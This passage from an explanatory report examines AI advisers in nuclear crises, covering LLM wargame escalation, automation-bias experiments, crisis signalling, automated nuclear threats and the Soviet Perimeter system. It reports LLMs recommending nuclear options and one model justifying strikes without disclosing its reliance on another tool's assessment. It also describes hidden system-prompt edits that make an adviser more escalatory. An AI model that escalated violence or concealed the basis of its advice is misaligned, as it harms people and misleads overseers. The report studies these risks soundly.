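| --- | --- | --- |
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for thoughts on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The added requests were under 50 words long, in a prompt of about 1,800 words. Adding a short summary of research on escalation, without a request to reflect on it, cut the score by only 8 per cent. With the de-escalation request, there were no nuclear actions. The crises still got worse over the 14 days, but either the lowest temperature or the de-escalation request cut the final day's score by about 40 per cent.

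Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. Their results show that the escalation in the original wargame could be changed. But they tested only one small model, and they scored any reduction in escalation as an improvement, even where firmness might have prevented an attack. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims.

Lower temperature probably helped because violent actions were rare choices with very high scores, and lowering the temperature makes rare choices rarer. But a low temperature could do harm if escalation is the model's most likely answer. An adviser that recommends a nuclear threat six times in ten at a temperature of 1 might recommend it nearly every time at 0. Its advice would then look stable, and the president would lose the warning that disagreement between answers provides.

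Changes to the prompt can also make escalation more or less likely. Elbaum and Panter halved escalation with a sentence or two, while the benchmark's added sentences raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options from 16 to 24 per cent. A vendor might add such a sentence to make the adviser sound more decisive, or an official might add one to win an argument with colleagues. The president would see only the recommendation, because such instructions are usually in a part of the prompt hidden from users. Tests done before the change would no longer describe the adviser in use.

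## Measuring how far people follow AI advice

An AI adviser's recommendation affects a crisis only if somebody acts on it. State A's president chose the option the adviser ranked first, but might have done so without AI. Experiments can show how much such advice changes what people do.

### Two opposite mistakes

Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias, which is trusting an automated system too much. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when an officer sends bombers into the air because of a false alarm. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an officer might ignore what looks like a launch on a satellite picture because the software did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting an automated system's advice even where it is more reliable than the alternative.

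An experiment on automation bias has to include cases where the advice is wrong, because when the advice is right, people who check it and people who trust it blindly can make the same choice. The experiment also needs a group that gets no advice, because some people would have made the same mistake on their own.

Ideally, another group would get the same wrong advice from a person. If that group followed it as often as the group advised by the AI, replacing the AI with a human adviser would not make people less likely to follow wrong advice.

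The number of mistakes caused by aversion and by automation bias depends on how often the aid is right. If it is right in 95 cases out of 100, staff who reject 20 per cent of its right advice and follow 60 per cent of its wrong advice will make 19 mistakes through aversion and 3 through automation bias. Persuading them to trust the aid more would probably reduce the total but lead them to follow more wrong advice, and the reduction would not be worth it if one of those extra mistakes was a nuclear launch.

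The right amount of trust can also differ between two messages from the same system. In calm times, an officer using the imaginary warning system from the earlier explanation of Bayes' rule should usually trust the system when it is silent but doubt it when it raises an alarm.

### An experiment based on Petrov's decision

The most direct evidence of automation bias in a nuclear crisis comes from a small experiment for an undergraduate thesis. It put 113 people in a position like Petrov's in 1983, when a computer reported an attack that other evidence did not support. Each participant read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had 105 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

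One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same indicators, which they believed came from an LLM trained on military data, though the experimenter controlled its contents. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One of the AI groups saw reliable assessments in all four, while the other saw an absurdly high estimate for a low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

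In that last crisis, 31.4 per cent of the people whose AI had always been right launched a strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen it fail. The wrong advice therefore raised the launch rate by 22.6 percentage points among people who had never seen the AI fail, relative to those with no AI. They had little reason to defer to the AI, because they could see all the evidence it used.

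The reliable AI also raised people's own estimates of the danger. Across all the crises, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61 per cent, close to the 60 per cent threshold used earlier to illustrate Ellsberg's model. An aid could therefore lead people to strike by raising their estimate above that level, even if they never decided to obey the aid.

The experiment was too small to measure the effect precisely. The percentages match 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. With groups of that size, the true effect of the reliable AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. About two-thirds of participants had no relevant expertise. The experiment also tested wrong advice in only one crisis and had no group advised by a human, who might have been just as persuasive.

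The low launch rate among people who had seen the AI fail could mean that they had learned to check the AI or simply to ignore it. Since the AI was wrong in the final crisis, both habits would have produced the same result. A further crisis, in which the AI correctly contradicted people's first impressions, would show which they had learned.

The thesis also tested two older LLMs on the crises, with ten runs for each version. When the AI aid had always been right, GPT-4's launches in the last crisis rose from none to four, and GPT-3.5's from none to nine. In five of those nine runs, GPT-3.5 justified the strike by writing that the indicators themselves looked dangerous, without mentioning the aid's assessment. An AI adviser that receives another tool's output could hide that tool's error in the same way.

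### Recognising aircraft in seconds

Much larger studies have used a simpler task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. A human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

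People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the cases where they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a moderate background know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits.

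Because AI advice may be right, a changed answer does not by itself show automation bias. The share of changes that correct a mistake is more useful evidence. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, this share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased, so those who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow it.

The well-tested human analyst persuaded participants most often, but when both advisers were still in testing, the AI was more persuasive than the human. Participants who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to change their answers. After AI advice, those who had got every practice picture right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

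Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where a careful observer could check the AI's opinion, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Judging from the totals, these appear to be percentages of all the easier trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. Using a model that allowed for practice scores and other differences, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent.

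The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because they appear to include trials in which a person's first answer was correct and they kept it when the AI agreed. Taken at face value, they would make aversion far more common than automation bias.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to evidence that an adviser was reliable. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

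West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

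### Deciding whether to approve a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a realistic copy of an AI targeting system, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was largest when strikes were likely to cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

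This experiment is good evidence against assuming that officers will approve whatever an AI recommends. But people in an experiment may take more care than officers who approve targets for hours at a time during a war, and Shereshevsky also urges caution about relying on a single study. Approving fewer of the AI's strikes is algorithm aversion only if the AI is at least as reliable as the human officers, since it is sensible to approve fewer strikes from a less reliable source.

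Distrust of AI led to fewer strikes in this experiment because the AI was recommending them. If an AI adviser recommended waiting while a general recommended an attack, the same distrust could make war more likely.

More detailed information removed the gap between the AI and the human officers. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike. Such explanations are useful if they help people check the advice, but they could also make wrong advice more convincing. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to give people explanations for both right and wrong advice.

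### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Decision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petrov-like thesis | 113 people, mostly without expertise | Whether to launch a nuclear strike, in 105 seconds | Strong automation bias, unless the AI had already failed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Whether an aircraft is hostile, in 7 or 10 seconds | Most changes of answer at moderate AI background |
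| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | The same | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Whether to approve a strike | Aversion, which explanations reduced |

High stakes may partly explain the aversion in the Israeli study, but they can't fully explain it, because people followed the AI too much in the Petrov-like experiment, where the stakes were nominally even higher. Time pressure may be part of the reason they did. Participants had about four seconds for each of the 25 indicators, so the AI's single percentage was a tempting shortcut.

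How far people follow AI advice also depends on the kind of question. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and an observer can learn to tell which. *A Cloudy Future*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Dietvorst and Bharti, who found that people may refuse even the best algorithm when outcomes are inherently uncertain, as in investing or medicine. An adversary's intentions are also inherently uncertain, so leaders may resist an AI estimate of them more than the aircraft studies suggest.

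People also respond to an aid's track record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that a failure increases distrust even of a normally very reliable system. Participants in the Petrov-like experiment saw only four results before the test. An officer who had used a good warning system every day for two years might trust it much more than they did.

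Training helps some people more than others. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025), Whyte's experimental study of homeland security and emergency management professionals, found that education did little to make people more prudent if they saw AI as a full replacement for their own work. An armed force that measured only a course's average effect could miss the people most likely to trust an AI too much.

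### The USS Vincennes

Ignoring a machine can also be deadly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. A crew member detected a military transponder signal, probably from another aircraft, and announced that an F-14 fighter was approaching.

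The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that Aegis, the ship's automated combat system, had recorded accurate data. When the crew fired, Aegis showed the aircraft at nearly 13,000 feet, still climbing and sending a transponder signal that civilian aircraft use. But crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship, and several later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed on the false reports without checking the display in front of him.

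The captain had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes, and had less than one minute for the final decision. Medical experts suggested that the crew's minds had rejected data that did not fit the attack they expected, a process they called "scenario fulfillment". This resembles the mistake Jervis described in governments, but it happened within minutes. The inquiry concluded that a captain who had relied only on the system's data "might not have engaged".

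Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion and say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, which goes further than the inquiry did. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis gave the crew no message saying "airliner" to overrule. They misread or ignored figures that should have made them doubt their own conclusion. Even reading the altitude correctly might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude alone would have settled the decision, while General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

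The design of Aegis may have contributed to the error. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, writes that the system had changed the airliner's tracking number and given the old one to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about the old number, the crew correctly answered that the aircraft, now the Navy jet, was descending.

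The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged that the aircraft was an airliner. Cox writes that the captain did not report this because he assumed the Vincennes's better radar would give its crew a clearer picture. His silence is closer to automation bias, since he trusted a more advanced system to prevent the mistake.

Automation bias probably contributed to two accidents involving the Patriot air-defence missile system in 2003, which killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn write that the system made errors in tracking aircraft and telling friend from enemy, and that its operators routinely defaulted to the automated settings. Telling crews to trust their systems more might have helped on the Vincennes but would have made the Patriot accidents more likely.

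### Leaders and their staff

None of these experiments tested heads of government. A president in a crisis would face enormous stakes and uncertain questions, would rarely have used the AI adviser before, and would have human experts in the room. Those conditions probably favour aversion. The conditions that favour automation bias are more common among warning officers and analysts, who may use the same aid every day, find that it is usually right, and have only minutes to check it.

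If staff follow AI advice more readily than presidents do, an AI error is more likely to reach a president through a staff briefing than directly from the AI, and the president's own distrust of AI may offer little protection.

Advice can also influence leaders who don't follow it completely. Researchers can measure this by asking for an estimate before and after the advice:

weight given to the advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

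Suppose State A's president first puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, hears the AI's estimate of 70 per cent and settles on 45 per cent. The president has given the advice a weight of one half. If the president then decided not to strike, an experiment that recorded only strikes would count the advice as rejected. But an estimate of 45 per cent could easily be enough to justify dispersing missiles, and in Ellsberg's model a state with a threshold of 40 per cent would strike.

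### Advice to a group

Presidents usually consult a group, and an AI adviser can change how its members influence one another. Chivvis and Kavanagh, drawing on their 2024 workshop, wrote that an AI adviser could present arguments against the group's preferred plan and add options nobody had suggested, which could make people less likely to fix on the first option they heard. But they also wrote that a group that trusted the AI too much could converge on its recommendation. One expert compared the AI's presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

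A group protects against a wrong recommendation only if its members judge the recommendation independently. Suppose each of five advisers has a 31 per cent chance of accepting the wrong advice, about the rate in the Petrov-like experiment. If they decide separately, the chance that at least three accept it is about 18 per cent. If four of them follow whoever speaks first, that chance is 31 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiments described here tested individuals and the workshop did not measure how often its experts changed their minds.

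The agency that builds the AI may also gain influence over the group. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that the best-funded agencies are likely to develop the most capable systems, and that developers can build in their own assumptions without meaning to. If the defence ministry supplied State A's only AI adviser, the president would hear the ministry's assumptions from both the minister and the AI.

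Fear of blame could also make officials follow advice they doubt. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes the worry that soldiers will take less care if they can blame an AI aid when things go wrong. Officials in a crisis may have an even stronger incentive to defer to the system, because they can blame it for a false warning they passed on but would have to explain why they dismissed a true one. Survey participants don't have to answer for rejecting an AI's advice, so experiments may underestimate how often officials would follow it.

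## Judging how an adversary will read automated signals

State B's leaders knew nothing about State A's AI adviser or how much anyone trusted it. They saw missiles moving and radars tracking their aircraft, and had to guess what State A's president intended. Anyone judging an AI system therefore has to ask how the adversary's leaders will interpret its effects.

### How states signal in a crisis

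States signal mainly by putting forces on alert, moving troops or ships, making public commitments, and sending private messages. All four are ambiguous. An alert may be a precaution, a movement shows what a state can do but not what it intends, and leaders may make a public commitment for voters. A government gives up almost nothing by sending a private message, so it can use the same words whether or not it is lying.

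An exchange in August 2025 shows how hard signals can be to read. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded online to Russia's "Dead Hand" nuclear launch system. President Trump replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). CSIS's *Trump Moves "Nuclear" Subs* notes that the United States rarely discusses submarine movements in public, and that the vague announcement gave Russia's military little useful intelligence. Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, still considers the signal a useful deterrent. DW reported that the Kremlin responded by urging restraint in nuclear rhetoric, which it could have done whether or not it took the signal seriously.

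### When a signal is worth believing

A costly signal is an act that shows resolve because it requires a sacrifice that a bluffing state would not make. Suppose that winning the dispute over the strait is worth 10 to a state resolved to fight for it and 4 to a bluffing one. Suppose also that the adversary gives way whenever it sees a show of force.

| Cost of the show of force | Net gain if resolved | Net gain if bluffing | Who sends it |
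| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | Only the resolved state |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | Both |

If the show of force costs 6, or anything between 4 and 10, only a resolved state will send it. An adversary that sees it could then raise its estimate of the chance that the state is resolved from 50 per cent to 100. If automation cuts the cost to 2, perhaps because uncrewed boats replace a destroyer and its sailors, both resolved and unresolved states will send the signal, so the adversary learns nothing from it and should keep its estimate at 50 per cent.

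An adversary that knows this may stop giving way. If it gives way less than half the time, a bluff costing 2 is no longer worthwhile, and the signal becomes somewhat informative again. But this happens only because the adversary now resists states that may be willing to fight. A resolved state may also look for a signal that still costs more than 4, which could be a more dangerous act.

State B can also misjudge how much effort the deployment took. If it doesn't know that deploying has become easy, it will mistake a bluff for resolve. It may ignore a serious warning if it wrongly assumes that software handled the whole deployment.

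*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) calls a signal like the deployment a sunk cost, because the state pays for it whatever happens next. Fearon contrasts this with tying hands, where leaders lose something only if they fail to carry out a threat or promise. Suppose fighting for the strait would leave State A 3 worse off than conceding it, so the president would rather concede. The president then promises on television never to concede, and breaking that promise would mean a loss of 6 in authority. Fighting is now the better choice, because it means a loss of 3 instead of 6. The promise is credible because it has changed what the president will do, but a crisis that would have ended in a concession can now end in war.

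In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, despite the greater risk of war, and they never bluff with either kind of signal. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) shows that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects of mobilisation: it costs money whatever happens, and it improves a state's chances if war comes. Mobilising therefore sinks costs and ties hands at once.

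### The threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described a more believable threat, which leaves the final decision partly outside the threatening state's control. Nobody in a rowing boat believes a passenger who threatens to tip it over and drown everyone, but they may give in if the passenger starts rocking it, because it could then tip over by accident. Schelling called the deliberate creation of such a shared risk brinkmanship, and described the risk as growing the further a state goes.

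Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel. Each day the wheel has a small, known chance of setting off total war, and the box's owner cannot stop the wheel until the adversary complies. At 1 per cent a day, the chance of war within 30 days is 26 per cent, so the threat makes sense only if the adversary can comply quickly. Schelling suggested that a more automatic box might even be safer, because the adversary would have less reason to hold out hoping the owner would relent.

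That argument works only if the adversary knows about the box, believes nobody can stop it and understands how to end the danger. An AI aid connected to State A's forces might create a similar risk even if none of these conditions is met. Schelling observed that a state can make such a threat without realising it. If the adversary doesn't realise it either, the risk of war rises and neither state has a reason to back down.

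### Movements that software starts or recommends

An adversary usually assumes that a leader chose the signals it sees. Suppose State B's analysts believe that State A would switch its coastal radars to tracking before nine attacks in ten, but does so on only one ordinary night in twenty. Given those beliefs, seeing the switch multiplies the odds of an attack by 18, which raises a 5 per cent chance to 49 per cent. But State A's engineers have linked the radars to a threat score that rises in every crisis, so the radars switch whether or not an attack is coming. In a crisis, the switch is therefore no evidence of an attack, and State B's estimate should stay at 5 per cent.

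State A's president chose to disperse the missiles, but State B took the speed of the dispersal as a sign that it had been planned in advance. Two governments can make each other more afraid this way even if a person approves every movement.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games held in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security. The players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to watch a rival, but worried that the rival's automated warning systems might not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. Most thought the risk was worth taking and relied on direct communication to correct any misreading.

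CSIS argues that software would be more likely to make the opposite mistake. Wars are rare and surveillance flights are common, so a system trained on past deployments would probably treat extra flights as routine. This argument is reasonable for software trained on a realistic mix of events, but not for a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and quiet days.

The games also compared players who knew how much AI the rival used with players who did not. In the first round, players who did not know chose mid-level signals in 60 per cent of their responses, partly to probe the rival, compared with 36 per cent for players who knew. The overall level of pressure did not differ significantly between the two groups. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the players who did not know retaliated more aggressively. The result is tentative because there were so few players,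 but it suggests that secrecy about AI could make an adversary respond more harshly.

A government can prevent some of these misreadings by requiring a named person to approve any change the adversary will see. Some responses, such as a ship's defence against an incoming missile, have to be automatic. The government could tell the adversary about those in peacetime and let it watch them in exercises, because an explanation first offered during a crisis would look like an excuse. For movements that a leader chooses, the decision aid could list beside each option how it would look to the adversary and how quickly the adversary expects such a move.

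### Threats backed by automation

A leader may also want the adversary to know that a computer is in charge. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation would work like this for nuclear threats. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other a computer would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Both versions said that British and American intelligence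 had confirmed the order, and the second also said that the system was switched on.

| Participants | Expected nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Expected accidental use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, but possibly by chance | Higher |
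| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | About 39 per cent in both cases | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. The second study used milder wording and omitted the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

The MPs' answers are the most interesting, because MPs have more influence over policy. Automation made them less willing to risk a nuclear attack, though it did not make them think one more likely. The effect amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, since nobody can bargain with it, or that they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

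*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports responses to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and an automated threat raised it by 0.56. Putin could therefore have gained about 70 per cent of the effect by making the threat explicit, without automating it. But explicit threats also made the British public more supportive of defence spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament.

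In August 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) used this research to warn that, although governments have thought of automated launch mainly as a defence, Russia could invade a country such as Estonia or Poland and use an automated threat to keep NATO out. Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. That is a fair summary of the first study, but it is too strong for the MPs, who did not find the automated threat more credible, and for the second study, which found no clear effect on willingness to back down.

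The experiments also left out the hardest problem a real government would face, proving that nobody can stop the system. Satellites cannot show that a computer has no hidden override, whereas a driver in a game of chicken can see the other throw a steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even an uncertain claim could frighten an adversary, and that a state could support it with a demonstration or public and private statements.

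An adversary might think such a threat was a bluff and take the action it was meant to deter, or might set the system off by accident, for example with an exercise that the sensors registered as an attack. The surest way to prevent both is to keep software out of the launch decision. Russia has made no public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to it, but those commitments are as hard to verify as the threat.

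### The Soviet Perimeter system

The nearest historical case is Perimeter, the Soviet system Medvedev alluded to. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993) reports in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that it was a secret exercise, which he learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system.

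In Blair's account, the General Staff first activated a radio station near Moscow by sending it part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. If the station's equipment then lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would assemble a launch order and transmit it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. Those rockets would fly over the missile fields for 30 minutes, broadcasting the order, and the nuclear missiles would launch without their local crews. In the 1984 exercise, the first missile relayed the order and the second launched in response.

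Writers disagree about whether a computer could have started the war. Blair writes that the station needed only a small team for mechanical tasks. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system that passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who still had to decide. Reiter (2025), in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, concludes that no state has ever given a computer the power to start a war, and that Perimeter is no exception. All these accounts place people in the bunker, so the dispute is about whether those people had a real choice or were just following a procedure. The General Staff also had to activate Perimeter first, which makes it much less automatic than the machine in the experiments.

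Soviet veterans of the programme have said that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own leaders. This explanation makes more sense than deterrence, because the Soviet Union kept the system secret, and an adversary cannot be deterred by a system it has never heard of. A leader who was sure that the country could retaliate even after his death had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. If that worked, Perimeter may have made a crisis safer in one respect, although Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch clearly rose in a crisis.

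### Deterrence against the ability to stop

An automated threat has to deter very well to make up for the lost chance to stop. The risk of nuclear use in a crisis is

P(nuclear use) = c × u + (1 − c) × f

where c is the chance that the adversary crosses the line, u is the chance that the weapons launch if it does, and f is the chance that they launch even though it hasn't. Suppose that with a human in control c is 20 per cent, u is 5 per cent and f is 0.1 per cent. The risk is then about 1 per cent. Now suppose automation halves c to 10 per cent but raises u to 95 per cent and f to 1 per cent. The risk rises to about 10 per cent.

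Even if the automated system never launched by mistake, it would have to cut the chance of a crossing from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent to match the human. The nine-point fall in MPs' support is much smaller than that. A government might still accept the extra risk for what it gains when the adversary backs down.

In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that governments almost never accept such a bargain because leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war. They therefore write loopholes into alliances, prefer sunk costs to tied hands, and refuse to let computers start wars. Reiter also finds that brinkmanship is largely a myth, and that fear of inadvertent war has almost never won a state concessions.

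This argument is persuasive about leaders who know they are giving up control. It is less reassuring about AI decision aids, because a government can lose some of its ability to stop without anyone choosing to give it up. Nobody asked State A's president about the radars, though the president would surely have refused to let software threaten State B.

### Messages that machines write, translate or read

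Private messages are the easiest signals to send, but leaders study them closely for clues about the sender. On 26 October 1962, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long, emotional letter about untying "the knot of war". Kennedy's advisers took its rambling style as a sign that Khrushchev had written it himself. A stiffer message with new demands came the next day, and Kennedy chose to answer mainly the first. If an LLM had polished both letters, Kennedy's advisers would have lost that clue.

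An LLM may also add meaning that nobody intended. It might write "all options remain on the table" because official statements often contain that phrase, while analysts in the other capital try to work out why the president used it. And if one office uses an LLM to draft warnings while another decides what to do, the warnings may not match the actions, as happened in Payne's games between LLMs.

Translation can make a boast sound like a threat. In 1956, Khrushchev's interpreter rendered one of his remarks to Western diplomats as "We will bury you", though it meant something closer to "We will outlast you". Software trained on many translations might have produced a milder version, but it might also have given one meaning without indicating that there was another.

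An LLM may also summarise the message for a busy leader on the receiving side. Suppose the message offers to withdraw ships if the other side stops its flights. If drafting, translation and summary each preserve that condition 95 per cent of the time, it reaches the leader only 86 per cent of the time. Without it, the leader reads either an unconditional concession or no offer. If the leader reads a concession and the ships stay where they are, the message looks like a lie.

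Governments can prevent much of this with a few simple steps. The leader should approve the final text, and a human translator should check every threat, offer and condition. The sender should send the original along with the translation, and the recipient should read the key sentences in full. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Machine translation could make such delays much shorter, even with a human check.

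### India's accidental missile launch of March 2022

Some signals are unintentional. On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew for about seven minutes and came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside the border. It had no warhead and damaged some property, but killed nobody.

Pakistan's air force tracked the missile. India did not use the military hotline to explain the launch. Pakistan gave the first public account the next day, when its military spokesman described an unarmed "high-speed flying object" and asked India what had happened. On 11 March, India's defence ministry said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch, and called it deeply regrettable. Pakistan found this inadequate and asked for a joint investigation, but India did not agree to one. In August, after its own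 inquiry, India dismissed three air force officers and blamed departures from standard procedure.

The circumstances helped prevent escalation here, but communication did not, since it came two days late. One missile without a warhead made no sense as an attack, nobody had died, and the two countries were not in a crisis, having renewed a ceasefire in Kashmir the year before. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. If so, Pakistani officers, much like Petrov, asked whether a real attack would look like this.

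During the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan's prime minister said that India had fired BrahMos missiles at targets including an airport in Rawalpindi. If the same stray launch had happened that week, it would have looked like part of the attack, and an Indian apology would have sounded like a trick.

Nothing public suggests that AI played any part in India's 2022 launch, but AI would make such an accident harder to explain. India first blamed a technical malfunction, then five months later blamed officers for not following procedures. If software had recommended or triggered the launch, engineers might never reproduce the fault, just as NORAD's staff could not reproduce the one behind their 1979 false alarm. A government would also hesitate to share records of what went wrong, because they would reveal how the system works. An adversary might doubt the explanation anyway, since a state that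 had fired on purpose to test its neighbour's defences would also blame the software.

To be believed, a state that fires a missile by accident must back its apology with an action it would be unlikely to take if it were planning an attack. It could stand down every missile of the same type for a week, where the adversary's satellites can see it. This would do little harm to a state that fired by accident but would greatly hinder one that is about to attack. A government can prepare in peacetime by deciding who may order the stand-down and drafting a message that could reach the other capital before the missile lands.

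## Running wargames with human players and AI aids

Most experiments on trust in AI test one person making one decision. In a crisis, staff pass an AI aid's estimate to a leader, who acts, the adversary reacts, and the aid assesses the reaction. Researchers could study that whole cycle by having people play the same crisis with and without an aid. They have run several crisis games about AI, but none of the best-known ones made this comparison.

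### Exploring a crisis or measuring an effect

In 1983 an American wargame called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), the result shocked the participants and helped shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

Proud Prophet was an exploratory game. Organisers usually run such games only once or twice, with complicated scenarios and few limits on what players can do, to find possibilities nobody had considered. One game can show that a limited war might get out of control, but not how often it would or which of the many decisions mattered most. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the value of such a game lies partly in how the players reach their decisions.

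In an experimental game, researchers simplify the rules, change one thing and play many times. Rautenbach gives the example of changing whether players have AI decision support. The method is older than modern AI. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game designed so that researchers could alter important variables and run the crisis again.

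Simplifying a game may remove whatever would have made people escalate. A sensible programme would use both exploratory and experimental games. Players in an exploratory game might mistake an automatic radar change for preparation to attack, and an experimental game could then measure how much more often players strike when they make that mistake.

### Designing a test of an aid

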